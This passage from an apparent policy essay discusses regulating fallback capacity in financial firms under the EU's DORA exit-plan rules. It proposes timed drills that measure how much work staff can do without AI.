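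In a year when nothing goes wrong, most of this spending makes no visible difference to customers. A rival that skips it can charge less, and its managers will look more efficient. Competition is therefore likely to reduce voluntary fallback capacity, even at companies whose managers understand its purpose.

A rule that applies to every competitor reduces this pressure. Airlines can't save money by dropping required pilot training, for example. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move each service to another provider or bring it in-house without disrupting its business. It must also test the plans sufficiently and review them periodically.

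DORA lets the amount of testing vary with a firm's size and risks, so a firm may have an exit plan without having rehearsed a full exit. TSB's failed migration shows the danger of partial testing.

A bank could also bring a service in-house by running an open AI model on its own computers. It could therefore have a sound exit plan and still have nobody who could do the work without AI. Supervisors could check for this by asking for the result of a timed drill, such as the share of a normal day's claims that staff settled without AI. If an insurer's share fell from 16% one year to 12% the next, the company and its supervisor would know that its fallback capacity was shrinking while there was still time to rebuild it.
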